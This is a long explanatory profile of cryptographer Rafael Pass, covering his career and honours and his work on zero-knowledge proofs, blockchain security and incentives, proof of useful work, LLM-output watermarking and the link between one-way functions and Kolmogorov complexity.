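# Rafael Pass: Career, Cryptography and Game Theory for Players Who Pay for Computation

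## Education, university posts and honors

Rafael Pass is a theoretical computer scientist who works on cryptography and its links with computational complexity and game theory. He trained in Stockholm and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined the Cornell faculty in 2006 and has been a professor at Tel Aviv University since 2023. Much of his reputation comes from his work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another of a fact without revealing anything else. It also rests on two collaborations. With Yanyi Liu, he tied the existence of one-way functions, on which most cryptography depends, to a question about how far a computer can compress a string of symbols. With the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern, he developed a game theory in which computation counts against a player's payoff.

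A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. A fast program can compute f(x) from x, but no efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplication is the usual candidate. A laptop can multiply two random 500-digit primes almost instantly, but cryptographers have long assumed that no ordinary computer can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

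A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Pass's doctoral thesis, *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge* (2006), describes a prover who shows that a large number N is the product of two primes, p and q, while keeping both secret. R&D World's *Zero Knowledge Proof may Answer Computer Security Question* (2013) gives the everyday example of a password, which an eavesdropper may intercept in transit unless the user can avoid sending any sensitive information.

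Cryptographers define "nothing else" precisely by using a simulator, an algorithm that reproduces what a verifier sees in a proof without the prover's help. Suppose a color-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped. A guesser would get twenty answers right in a row about once in a million attempts, so twenty right answers persuade her that the balls differ. But she could have written the whole record herself by tossing the coin twenty times and noting the correct answer beside each toss, so she learns nothing else from it, including which ball is red.

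Pass's work with Halpern starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep right or both keep left. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they collide, and either driver would have done better by switching.

### From Stockholm to MIT

Pass earned his first degree, a *civilingenjör* (a combined bachelor's and master's) in engineering physics, from the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm in 2000, according to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Rafael Nat Josef Pass*. In 2004 he added a licentiate in computer science, a Swedish research degree below the doctorate. *Rafael Pass*, a biography from Cornell's online teaching arm, eCornell, also mentions work in finance for J.P. Morgan and PricewaterhouseCoopers and study of logic and philosophy at the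 Sorbonne in Paris. It gives no dates for these, so it is unclear how they fit around his Swedish degrees.

In the acknowledgments of his thesis, Pass traces his interest in cryptography to his studies with Johan Håstad in Stockholm. He writes that Håstad listened to half-baked ideas and had a gift for extracting the core of an argument, and that Håstad's belief in him gave him the confidence to go to MIT.

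His supervisor there was Silvio Micali, who had introduced zero-knowledge proofs with Shafi Goldwasser and Charles Rackoff. Pass thanks Micali for his patience and for long hours spent teaching him to write up scientific ideas, and Goldwasser for courses that opened a new world to him. He says his first co-author, Alon Rosen, put up with his worst writing and guided him from then on. His thesis, dated June 2006, ties the limit on what a verifier can learn to the computation the verifier actually performs.

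### Cornell, Tel Aviv and the Technion

Cornell hired Pass as an assistant professor in 2006, gave him tenure as an associate professor in 2012 and made him a full professor in 2018. In 2013 he joined Cornell Tech, the university's graduate campus in New York City. Tel Aviv University's Institute for Advanced Study named him a Distinguished Scholar in 2021, and he became a professor at the university in 2023. Tel Aviv University lists both this professorship and the one at Cornell as current. In January 2023 he was director of the Checkpoint Institute for Information Security, according to MIT News' *Six with ties to MIT honored as 2022 ACM Fellows*.

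His position has since changed. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, dated June 8, Pass (2026) describes himself as a faculty member at Cornell Tech and at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa. He also belongs to the Jacobs Institute, which Cornell and the Technion run together. He remains on the Tel Aviv faculty but is on leave. The Tel Aviv staff page is undated and doesn't mention the leave, so Pass's own statement is the better source.

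Cornell gave Pass the Fiona Ip Li and Donald Li Excellence in Teaching Award in 2012 and the Cornell Tech Faculty Teaching Award in 2021. His textbook *A Course in Networks and Markets* (Pass, 2019) uses game theory to study how people and firms behave when they are connected to one another. It covers traffic, matching markets, auctions, voting, web search and the spread of behavior through social networks. It also covers beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, and how they affect auctions and markets. Readers need to be comfortable with definitions and proofs, but an appendix teaches the probability.

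### Blockchain companies

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central authority. In November 2017 Elaine Shi, then a Cornell professor, announced a blockchain project called Thunder Token at the developer conference for Ethereum, a large blockchain. The project drew on Thunderella, a protocol that she and Pass had published that year, according to *Cornell Professor Claims Blockchain Advances with Thunder Token Debut* (2017). Built In's company profile *ThunderCore* also credits research by both professors for the technology of the ThunderCore blockchain, though being credited for research is not the same as holding a job at the company.

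First-hand evidence shows that Pass was consulting for a more recent firm, Pearl Research Labs, when he wrote the June 2026 paper. The paper is about "proof of useful work", a design used by the Pearl Network, a new blockchain. In Bitcoin, computers called miners compete for newly issued coins by solving puzzles whose answers have no other use. Under proof of useful work, the puzzle is a computation someone would pay for anyway. Pearl uses matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in running an AI model. The obvious objection is that an attacker trying to outcompute the honest miners could sell the useful output and so attack almost for free.

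Pass answers with a market model. Let e be the cost of one unit of computing, p the price of one unit of inference (running a trained model for a customer), V the dollar value of the coins issued with each block of the ledger, and S the network's total mining power. A "duplex" operation does both jobs at some loss: it yields 1/γ units of mining power and 1/α units of inference, where γ and α are at least 1. Anyone may enter the market, so wherever duplex work goes on, its profit falls to zero:

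V/(γS) + p/α − e = 0, which rearranges to γ(e − p/α) × S = V.

The left side of the second equation is the cost of matching the whole network's mining power, minus the revenue from selling the useful output. This net cost equals the block reward, as in Bitcoin, where eS = V. Useful work makes each unit of mining power cheaper, but honest miners get the same discount, and more of them join until it is used up.

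With Pass's illustrative overheads, α = γ = 1.3, a unit of mining power costs 30 cents net of sales if computing costs a dollar a unit and inference sells at cost. For the same block reward, the network then has about three and a third times the mining power of a Bitcoin-style one, and an attacker must match that larger amount. This holds as long as the block reward is worth less than 30 percent of spending on inference in the same period. Above that level, the reward starts to subsidize inference, its price drops below cost and customers buy more of it.

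The algebra is sound, but it assumes a market that has already settled, with so many small participants that none can move prices. It does not cover an attacker who gets cheap hardware before others can enter. Readers may want to keep the consulting arrangement in mind, since the conclusion favors the kind of system that Pearl has launched.

### Watermarks for AI text

Pass has also worked on how to tell whether a machine wrote a text, a problem with a direct bearing on AI policy. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) take a cryptographic approach to it in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*. They call it a "prevalent and concerning issue" and note that several developers have pledged to adopt watermarks, hidden signals that a detector can find. Noam Mazor is a regular collaborator, and dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists at least four preprints that he and Pass wrote together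 in 2024.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a weighted list of options. The watermarks are undetectable, meaning that without a secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish marked text from the model's ordinary output. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had earlier shown how to make such watermarks with a pseudorandom code, a string that looks random but that the holder of the key can recognize even after it has been damaged. When two words are equally likely to come next, the next bit of the code can determine which is chosen, and because that bit looks random, the text looks no different. When one word is almost certain to come next, the code can have almost no effect on the choice.

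That last case is the hard one, and it includes much ordinary prose. Earlier schemes that survive editing required many tokens to carry an amount of randomness (entropy) that grows with the size of the model's vocabulary, unless they relied on strong assumptions about the distribution of the output. The scheme by Mazor and colleagues needs only one bit of entropy, the amount in a fair coin toss, from a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage. Assuming, as is standard, that noisy equations are hard to decode, their watermark survives the random replacement of any fraction of the tokens below one half.

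Random deletions are harder to handle, and the proof for them requires the errors left by the embedding step to behave like independent random bit flips. The three authors consider this condition rather unrealistic for natural language. The condition also excludes known tricks such as the "emoji attack", in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then removes the emojis. The paper's guarantee against deliberately chosen edits covers only a small fraction of edits and relies on a different assumption, so a patient paraphraser could still defeat the watermark.

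### Fellowships and prizes

As a junior professor at Cornell, Pass received a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship in 2009 and an Alfred P. Sloan Fellowship in 2011. He then received a Wallenberg Academy Fellowship, a Swedish award. Tel Aviv's page dates it to 2013, but the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Rafael Pass* lists him among the fellows of 2012, with KTH as his institution. The foundation describes his subject as trust between strangers online. For example, a bidder in an internet auction must trust that the rules are fair and the highest bid wins, and someone applying to a bank for a home loan wants to send salary details that nobody else can read.

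Pass belongs to the 2022 class of Fellows of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, although the Tel Aviv page gives the year as 2023. That date matches the year of the announcement, since ACM (2023) named the 57 Fellows of the 2022 class in January 2023. In its complete list of Fellows, ACM (2024) marks the 2023 inductees with an asterisk, and Pass has none. MIT News gives his citation as "for contributions to the foundations of cryptography."

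Within months, on April 19, 2023, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) named Pass one of seven new Fellows, "for fundamental contributions to theoretical cryptography and service to the cryptography community." His work on one-way functions had already won a best-paper award at the CRYPTO conference in 2021 and a prize from the US National Security Agency in 2022. The European Research Council now also funds this work through an Advanced Grant for a project named KolmoCrypt.

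## Zero-knowledge proofs and protocols, from the MIT thesis to blockchains

### Precise zero knowledge

The original definition of zero knowledge requires a polynomial-time simulator for every polynomial-time verifier. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, the length of the input. The definition therefore allows a simulator that takes n^50 steps for a verifier that takes n² steps. When n is 100, a laptop finishes n² steps almost instantly, but n^50 is 10^100 steps, which no computer will ever finish.

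*Local zero knowledge* (Micali and Pass, 2006) introduced a stricter notion, which Pass calls precise zero knowledge in his thesis. Earlier work had already compared the simulator's average running time with the verifier's worst-case running time. Pass shows why that isn't enough with the example of a verifier that takes n^50 steps with probability 0.01, depending on the messages it receives, and n steps otherwise. Its worst case is n^50, so a simulator that always takes n^50 steps meets even the tightest version of the older standard.

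This happens with a classical protocol by Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir. Its simulator runs the verifier n² times, with new messages each time, to extract information that lets it fake the proof. The chance that every run is fast is 0.99^(n²), which for n = 30 is about one in 8,500. The simulator therefore almost always has a slow run and needs 30^50 steps, a number with 74 digits, to reproduce what the verifier usually sees in 30 steps. A verifier who gets the same thing from the prover in 30 steps has gained something from the conversation.

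Precise zero knowledge fixes this by comparing the simulator's running time with the verifier's in each run separately. If the verifier takes t steps in a run, the simulator must reproduce what the verifier saw in about the same time, say 2t steps.

The difference matters when people want to be able to deny that a conversation took place. Suppose you prove your identity to a gatekeeper and don't want to leave evidence of your visit. With an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the gatekeeper could have forged the record of the conversation, so it should convince nobody else. But if forging it takes n^50 steps and the gatekeeper evidently had time for only n, the record becomes plausible evidence that you were there. With a precise proof, the gatekeeper could have forged the record in twice the time the real conversation took.

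The definition also keeps its meaning if P = NP, that is, if computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they are wrong, a polynomial-time verifier could find the secrets behind the usual zero-knowledge proofs on its own, and the classical guarantee would protect very little. Precise zero knowledge doesn't refer to polynomial time, so it can protect facts that are laborious but feasible to discover. Pass imagines a researcher who spends n^5 steps finding a correlation between race and wealth in a public database. She wants to prove that she has found it without making it easier to discover another correlation, such as one between race and a disease. Both can be computed in polynomial time, so the classical definition offers no protection here.

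An easy statement has a trivial precise proof, in which the prover stays silent and the verifier does all the computation. The challenge is to find precise proofs that an honest verifier can check much faster than it could settle the question alone.

Pass proved that precise zero-knowledge proofs with "black-box" simulators exist only for trivial kinds of statement. These simulators send messages to the verifier and read its replies but don't examine how it works. All the classical protocols, and all those practical enough to use, have simulators of this kind. His constructions use a simulator that first estimates roughly how the verifier's running time is distributed, then limits the time it spends on reruns to suit the run it has to reproduce. Under standard assumptions, this gives precise zero-knowledge proofs for every statement in NP and, more broadly, for everything that has an interactive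 proof.

The thesis also applies the idea to encryption. With a precisely secure scheme, anything a reader can compute from the encrypted message in t steps, he could compute from the message's length alone in about 2t steps. Pass observes that any secure scheme whose output looks random already has this property, which gives some theoretical support to the old belief that good encryption should scramble a message.

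### Many proofs at once

Online, an attacker can take part in many proofs at once and choose the order of the messages. He might open a second session halfway through the first and a third halfway through the second, then use what he receives in one to decide what to send in another. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and Amit Sahai introduced concurrent zero knowledge to deal with such attacks.

Known protocols needed extra rounds of messages to provide this protection. With black-box simulators, the number of rounds must grow at least roughly as fast as the logarithm of n. Researchers had found protocols that nearly matched this limit, but nobody knew how to build one with a constant number of rounds under a reasonable assumption about which problems are hard. Chung, Lin and Pass showed how in *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero Knowledge From P-Certificates* (2013).

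They started from a protocol that Boaz Barak published in 2001. The prover first commits to a string, which fixes the string while keeping it hidden. An honest prover commits to a string of zeros. The verifier then sends a long random string, r, and the prover shows that either the statement is true or the committed string is a program that outputs r when given some short input, without revealing which. A cheating prover fails because it had to commit before seeing r. The simulator, however, has the verifier's code. It commits to that code, which produces r, so it can complete the proof without knowing why the statement is true.

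When many sessions run at once, r may depend on the prover's messages in all the others. The simulator must therefore commit to a program that also generates those messages, and so to a version of its own code. If the attacker nests the sessions, the simulator has to prove something about a computation that includes making another proof, and so on for each level of nesting. If each proof takes only twice as long to make as the computation it describes, thirty nested sessions multiply the work by 2^30, or more than a billion. In general, the simulator can handle only about log n levels of nesting.

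P-certificates avoid this repeated work. A P-certificate is a short proof that a given polynomial-time computation produces a given output. The prover sends it in a single message, and checking it takes a fixed amount of time, however long the computation was. Once the simulator has certified part of its own computation for one session, it can reuse the certificate in every other session instead of repeating the computation, because the certificate isn't tied to a conversation with a particular verifier.

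Each new session, however, adds certificates to the input of the sealed program, and a cheating prover could include r in that input if it were both long and freely chosen. Chung and colleagues prevent this with a tree of certificates. One second-level certificate shows that a fixed program generated n first-level certificates, one third-level certificate does the same for n second-level ones, and so on. Since the number of messages is polynomial in n, a constant number of levels is enough. Fewer than n certificates at each level remain uncertified, so the freely chosen part of the input stays short.

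The protocol needs collision-resistant hash functions (functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output), a standard assumption in cryptography. It also assumes the existence of "strong" P-certificates, which must resist forgery by attackers with slightly more than polynomial time. The best candidate for these certificates comes from a proof system that Micali designed. It replaces a random verifier with a hash function, and other researchers have built artificial protocols for which that replacement fails. Chung and colleagues reply that these counterexamples don't apply to protocols like Micali's, which are unconditionally secure when the hash function is truly random.

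A failure would at least be detectable, because anyone could rerun the computation and expose a valid-looking certificate for a false claim. Earlier approaches to a constant number of rounds had in effect assumed that a suitable simulator exists without saying how to build one, which is little help to someone who needs to argue that a record could be a forgery. In parallel work, Ran Canetti, Huijia Lin and Omer Paneth built a protocol that needs only collision-resistant hash functions and a public random string shared by all parties, but its number of rounds still grows with n.

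Pass said the new protocol needed as few as ten exchanges, but called it "purely theoretical" at that point (Steele, 2013, *'Zero knowledge' may answer computer security question*).

Pass had found another way to reduce the number of rounds in 2003, by allowing the simulator quasi-polynomial time, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam later obtained constant-round concurrent proofs in *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* by counting quasi-polynomial time as efficient for attackers too.

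His work on non-malleable commitments deals with an attacker who intercepts and alters messages between two parties. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, an ordinary commitment hides your bid but might still let a rival turn it into a commitment to a bid one dollar higher. A non-malleable commitment prevents the rival from doing this.

### How much delay Bitcoin can survive

Pass's best-known analysis of Bitcoin also deals mainly with an attacker who controls the timing of messages. Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, and a miner must solve a puzzle to add one. Honest miners always extend the longest chain they have seen. A new block takes time to spread, and miners who haven't yet received it waste their effort on an outdated chain. Without this delay, honest miners would nearly always work on the same chain. Earlier proofs of Bitcoin's security had either left out such delays or covered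 only certain attacks.

Pass, Seeman and shelat (2016), in *Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol in Asynchronous Networks*, proved that the protocol can withstand any attack as long as delays have a known limit and the puzzles are hard enough. Divide time into short rounds in which each of n miners makes one attempt at the puzzle, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The attacker controls a fraction ρ of the computing power and can delay any message by up to Δ rounds. Let α be the chance that some honest miner finds a block in a given round, which is about (1 − ρ)np, and let β = ρnp be the average number of blocks that the attacker finds per round. The honest miners will agree on all but the last few blocks if, for some positive margin δ,

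α(1 − (2Δ + 2)α) ≥ (1 + δ)β.

The left side is roughly the rate at which honest miners find blocks that have no other honest block within Δ rounds before or after them. Such a block has time to reach everyone and becomes the end of the one longest chain, unless the attacker interferes with a block of its own that it found at around the same time. If these isolated honest blocks outnumber the attacker's blocks, the attacker can't interfere with all of them, and the honest miners come back into agreement. The chance that they still disagree about a block falls exponentially as more blocks are added after it.

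For a numerical example, let c be the average time between blocks divided by the maximum delay. Leaving out terms that are negligible in practice, the condition becomes

(1 − ρ)(1 − 2(1 − ρ)/c) > ρ.

Bitcoin aims for one block every ten minutes. With a delay of ten seconds, c is 60. If the attacker has 49.57 percent of the computing power, the left side is about 0.4958, so the condition just holds. A delay of one minute makes c equal to 10 and lowers the limit on the attacker's share to 47.2 percent. If blocks arrive less than two delays apart on average, the condition fails for every value of ρ, so the theorem guarantees nothing. This is one reason a blockchain can't simply speed up by making its puzzles easier.

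For ten-minute blocks and ten-second delays, the result is close to the best possible. Pass and colleagues describe an attack that works with more than 49.79 percent of the computing power, in which the attacker delays each honest block for as long as possible while mining its own. If there is no limit on delays, even an attacker with a tiny share of the computing power can win by holding back everyone else's blocks until its own chain is longer. The bounds are less exact when blocks come quickly, though other researchers have since improved them. The analysis also assumes a perfectly random hash function and a fixed puzzle difficulty, whereas Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks.

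### Fair pay for miners

The theorem assumes that miners who follow the rules control most of the computing power, but Bitcoin's rewards can make breaking the rules profitable. In "selfish mining", which Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer analyzed, a miner keeps a new block secret. When an honest miner announces a competing block, the selfish miner immediately releases the hidden one and tries to get it to the other miners first. If they build on it, the honest block drops out of the chain and its finder earns nothing.

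In his lecture slides *Permisionless Consensus*, Pass calculates the rewards for an attacker who has a third of the computing power and wins every such race. Out of every three blocks, honest miners find two and the attacker finds one. The attacker's block displaces one of the honest blocks, so each side keeps one and the attacker collects half the rewards. In general, an attacker with a share ρ of the computing power can collect ρ/(1 − ρ) of the rewards, which is two-thirds with 40 percent of the power and nearly everything with just under half.

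In *FruitChains* (2017), Pass and Shi removed most of this advantage by paying miners for "fruits" instead of blocks. Each attempt at the puzzle gives a miner a chance to find a block and a separate chance to find a fruit, which is easier. Transactions go into fruits, and fruits go into blocks. As *Securing Parallel-chain Protocols under Variable Mining Power* (2021) explains, each fruit also points to a recent block that the network has already settled on.

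Now a selfish miner who displaces an honest block gains little, because another honest miner can put the same fruits into a later block. Fruits also expire if they don't get into a block soon enough, to keep a miner from hoarding them and releasing them all at once to dominate part of the chain.

Pass and Shi prove that, with overwhelming probability, honest miners with a fraction φ of the computing power get at least (1 − δ)φ of the rewards over any long enough stretch of the chain. The designer can make δ as small as they like, but a smaller δ requires a longer stretch. No coalition with less than half the computing power can increase its rewards by more than a factor of 1 + 3δ by cheating. If δ is 1 percent, a coalition with a third of the power can get at most about 34.3 percent of the rewards, compared with 50 percent under selfish mining in Bitcoin. Following the rules is therefore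 an approximate Nash equilibrium, even for groups of miners who cooperate.

Because the equilibrium is only approximate, miners may still gain slightly by deviating. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (2022) objects that miners get nothing for including other people's fruits. A miner who ignores them and fills its own fruits with dummy transactions avoids most of the network traffic, and even a small saving could outweigh a penalty of almost zero. The paper also says that trying to spend the same coins twice is free in FruitChains. In Bitcoin, an attacker whose secret chain loses also loses the block rewards on it, but FruitChains pays nothing for blocks. The protection also covers only the fruits. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) notes that selfish miners may still be able to displace blocks, so the fairness proof would no longer apply if a designer rewarded blocks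 too.

Pass and Shi also hoped to make mining pools less necessary. Pools are a concern because their leaders may choose which transactions go into a block, and Stouka and Zacharias's *On the decentralization of Fruitchains* reports that three pools had most of the computing power. Small miners join pools for regular payouts, since on their own they might wait years for a block. Fruits are easier to find than blocks, so miners who work alone would have a steadier income. Pass says in his slides that Ethereum now uses similar ideas, though it no longer relies on mining.

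### What useful work saves

FruitChains still uses computing power on puzzles that serve no other purpose. Proof of useful work would apply that power to useful problems. In Pass's market model from the previous section, matching the network's entire mining power has a net cost of V, the value of the block reward. A majority attack needs only half that power, so it costs V/2, the same as in Bitcoin.

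This assumes that the attack crashes the coin's price and makes the attacker's block rewards worthless. If the attacker could sell them at full price, the attack would have no net cost, but Pass points out that the same is true of Bitcoin.

The savings are smaller than the name "useful work" suggests. With Pass's illustrative overhead of 1.3, a network whose block rewards are worth less than 30% of total spending on inference is no less wasteful than Bitcoin with the same block reward. Customers get the same amount of inference at the same price, and the extra cost of doing both jobs at once is at least as large as what the network saves on pure mining.

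When θ is above 0.3, the block reward subsidizes inference, so customers buy some that is worth less to them than it costs to produce. At θ = 0.5, inference that costs a dollar to produce sells for about 87 cents. How much more customers buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Pass finds that if the elasticity is a constant ε above 1, useful work in this subsidized range benefits society more than Bitcoin-style mining with the same θ only if θ is below 1/(ε − 1). If the elasticity is 2, this means block rewards must be worth less than total spending on inference.

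The extra inference also uses electricity. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of the market in which electricity is the only cost, doing both jobs at once has no overhead and the block reward stays fixed. In its example, useful computing initially uses 1 unit of electricity and mining uses another 0.25. The price elasticity of demand for computing is 3 at the starting price. After the switch to useful work, the mining reward lowers the price of computing by a sixth, and demand rises by half. Total electricity use rises 20 percent, from 1.25 units to 1.5, even though the useless mining has stopped.

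With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives a fall of about 11 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for matrix multiplication, which Pearl uses as its work. Hull and Sattath cite a figure of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, but more recent studies of cloud computing mostly find values between about 0.5 and 0.94. If those values apply to matrix multiplication, useful work would reduce electricity use somewhat, but by far less than the 99.988 percent that Ethereum saved when it gave up mining in 2022.

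## One-way functions and Kolmogorov complexity

Commitments, private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. When f is easy to compute, it is easy to check whether f(x) equals a given y, so if P equaled NP, a computer could also find such an x efficiently.

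Cryptographers therefore rely on functions that have resisted attack so far. The main candidates come from factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography*, Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion, complains that each function is studied by a different set of experts. If someone found a fast way to factor numbers, we would learn little about the other candidates.

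In 1985 Leonid Levin found a function that is one-way if any function is. Roughly, it reads the first log n bits of its input as a program, runs that program on the rest and outputs the result. If a one-way function exists, some fixed program computes it, and a random input starts with that program about one time in n. Anyone who could nearly always invert Levin's function could therefore invert that one-way function too. Eric Allender, a computer scientist at Rutgers, calls the construction "very artificial", since nobody would have studied it for any other reason. Cryptographers wanted a problem that people already cared about.

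### How far a string can be compressed

The strings 99999999999999999999 and 03729563829603547134 are equally likely to come up when you pick twenty digits at random, but only the second looks random. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov explained the difference using the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, which is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A program can describe the first string as "twenty 9s", while the second may have no description shorter than itself.

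No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose a program a million characters long could. A second program could then use it to check strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least two million. The second program would be only slightly longer than a million characters, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than two million characters can print.

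A time limit removes the contradiction, because the second program takes an enormous time to run. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. You can compute it by running every program of up to about n bits for t(n) steps and taking the length of the shortest one that prints x. This always works, but a 100-bit string requires trying about 10^30 programs. Soviet researchers were already studying the problem in the 1960s as one that might require brute-force search.

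### The Liu-Pass theorem

Pass became interested in the link between this problem and one-way functions as a graduate student in 2004. He later tried to persuade several of his students to work on it, but none would take the risk until Yanyi Liu, whom he described to Quanta as "fearless," came to Cornell.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved the following for every constant ε > 0 and every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n:

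One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average.

"Mildly hard on average" means that for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of the strings of length n, for all large enough n.

The word "mildly" matters because a rough answer is easy. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings have a program shorter than 990 bits, because there are too few programs that short, so an algorithm that always answers "1,000" is nearly always close. Liu and Pass showed that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do much better than this, even if it only has to get within a fixed multiple of log n bits of the right answer.

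For one direction of the proof, assume that K^t is mildly hard on average. Every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c, that just contains the string and prints it. Liu and Pass define a function f that takes a length ℓ, between 1 and n + c, and a string of n + c bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits of that string as a program for t(n) steps and outputs ℓ and the result, y.

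Inverting f means finding a program of length ℓ that prints y within the time limit. Anyone who can do this can compute K^t(z) for a string z by trying lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on until one yields a program that prints z.

The inverter only has to work on typical outputs of f, but the theorem is about uniformly random strings. If z has complexity w, however, f outputs the pair (w, z) with probability at least 1/(n + c) × 2^(−w). Since w is at most n + c, no string is much rarer among the outputs of f than among random strings. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, a string is at most about a million times rarer, so an inverter that fails on one output in a billion gives the wrong complexity for at most about one random string in a thousand.

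So if K^t is mildly hard, every efficient attacker fails to invert f at least a small fraction of the time. This makes f a "weak" one-way function, and Andrew Yao had already proved that any weak one-way function can be turned into a full one.

The other direction uses a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The seed and the generator's code form a short program for the output, so the output has low complexity. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t correctly for every string would distinguish this output from a random string. Earlier researchers had used this argument to show that K^t must be hard to compute in the worst case.

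An algorithm that is only usually right might make all its mistakes on the generator's outputs. If the generator doubles a 1,000-bit seed, its outputs are at most one in 2^1,000 of all 2,000-bit strings, so an algorithm could get every one of them wrong and still almost never err on a random string. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits and keeps nearly all the randomness of the seed. If it stretches 1,000 bits to 1,020 and never repeats an output, its outputs make up about one in a million of all 1,020-bit strings. An algorithm that errs on one string in a billion can then be wrong on at most about one output in a thousand.

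Such a generator is easy to build from a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. For other functions, Liu and Pass's generator uses a rough guess of how many inputs share an output and adjusts to that number. The guess is usually wrong, and when it is, the output may not look random at all. The proof still works because the generator works on the seeds for which the guess is right, and these aren't too rare.

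Ishai called the proof "breakthrough work on the foundations of cryptography", and Allender called it "a lovely insight". Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, pointed out that anyone who believes in cryptography now more or less has to believe that this version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute. Liu and Pass also presented the paper as a winner of the US National Security Agency's Best Cybersecurity Paper Competition.

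The function f is too complicated for practical use, though Ishai doesn't consider this a fundamental limitation. Pass says that if someone broke f, every other scheme could be broken too. The theorem establishes this only for what happens as n grows, so an engineer can't use it to choose a safe key length, and a practical attack on f at one length might not lead to a practical attack on another cipher.

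### A small gap with P versus NP behind it

The 2020 theorem requires a time limit chosen in advance. A measure Levin proposed in 1973 instead adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds one bit. A program of n/10 bits that runs for 2^(n/10) steps has a total of n/5 bits, even though its running time is impractical when n is large.

*Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) summarizes what Liu and Pass proved about this measure in a paper that won a best-paper award at CRYPTO 2021. Their result depends on what kind of mistake an algorithm may make. A "two-sided error" algorithm may occasionally give a wrong answer without warning, while an "errorless" one must either answer correctly or report failure, which it may do only rarely.

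Infinitely-often one-way functions exist if and only if Levin's measure is mildly hard on average for two-sided error algorithms. These functions are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not for all. Similarly, EXP ≠ BPP if and only if the measure is mildly hard on average for errorless algorithms. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and BPP is the class solvable in polynomial time with random choices and a small chance of error. EXP ≠ BPP is a very weak assumption, since it requires only that randomness can't reduce every exponential-time computation to polynomial time.

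The same problem characterizes both cryptography and this much weaker assumption, and the only difference is whether an algorithm may sometimes answer wrongly or must report failure instead. This can matter a great deal. For example, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and 1,000n random constraints, each involving three variables, almost never has a solution, so an algorithm that always answers "no solution" is nearly always right. An errorless algorithm must rule out every solution before giving that answer, and Liu and Pass noted in 2020 that nobody knew an efficient way to do this.

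Closing the gap would mean showing that if the measure is hard for errorless algorithms, it is also hard for algorithms with two-sided error. Liu and Pass proved that this would imply P ≠ NP. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and BPP equals P. But EXP is provably larger than P, so EXP ≠ BPP, and with the gap closed, this would imply that one-way functions exist, which is a contradiction.

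The pessimistic reading is that the gap is very hard to close. Liu and Pass also offer a more hopeful one, that one could prove P ≠ NP by designing an algorithm that solves the problem without errors, even though it relies on a procedure that sometimes makes them.

### From typical strings to the hardest ones

Cryptographers would prefer to assume only that a problem is hard in the worst case, so that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Ideally the problem would also be NP-complete, which means that an efficient way to solve it would yield one for every problem in NP. One-way functions would then exist as long as efficient randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. Cryptographers call proving this the field's "holy grail".

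In *On One-way Functions and the Worst-case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Liu and Pass found the first problem whose worst-case hardness is equivalent to the existence of one-way functions. The problem is to distinguish strings that a short, fast program can output from strings that no fast program can compress. An algorithm only has to handle strings of low "computational depth", the difference between a string's time-bounded and unbounded Kolmogorov complexity.

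One example of a deep string is the first n-bit string in alphabetical order that no fast program can compress. Its time-bounded complexity is about n by definition, but a short program can find it given unlimited time. Liu and Pass consider such strings unnatural and exclude them, but no algorithm can check in general whether a string is shallow enough to include.

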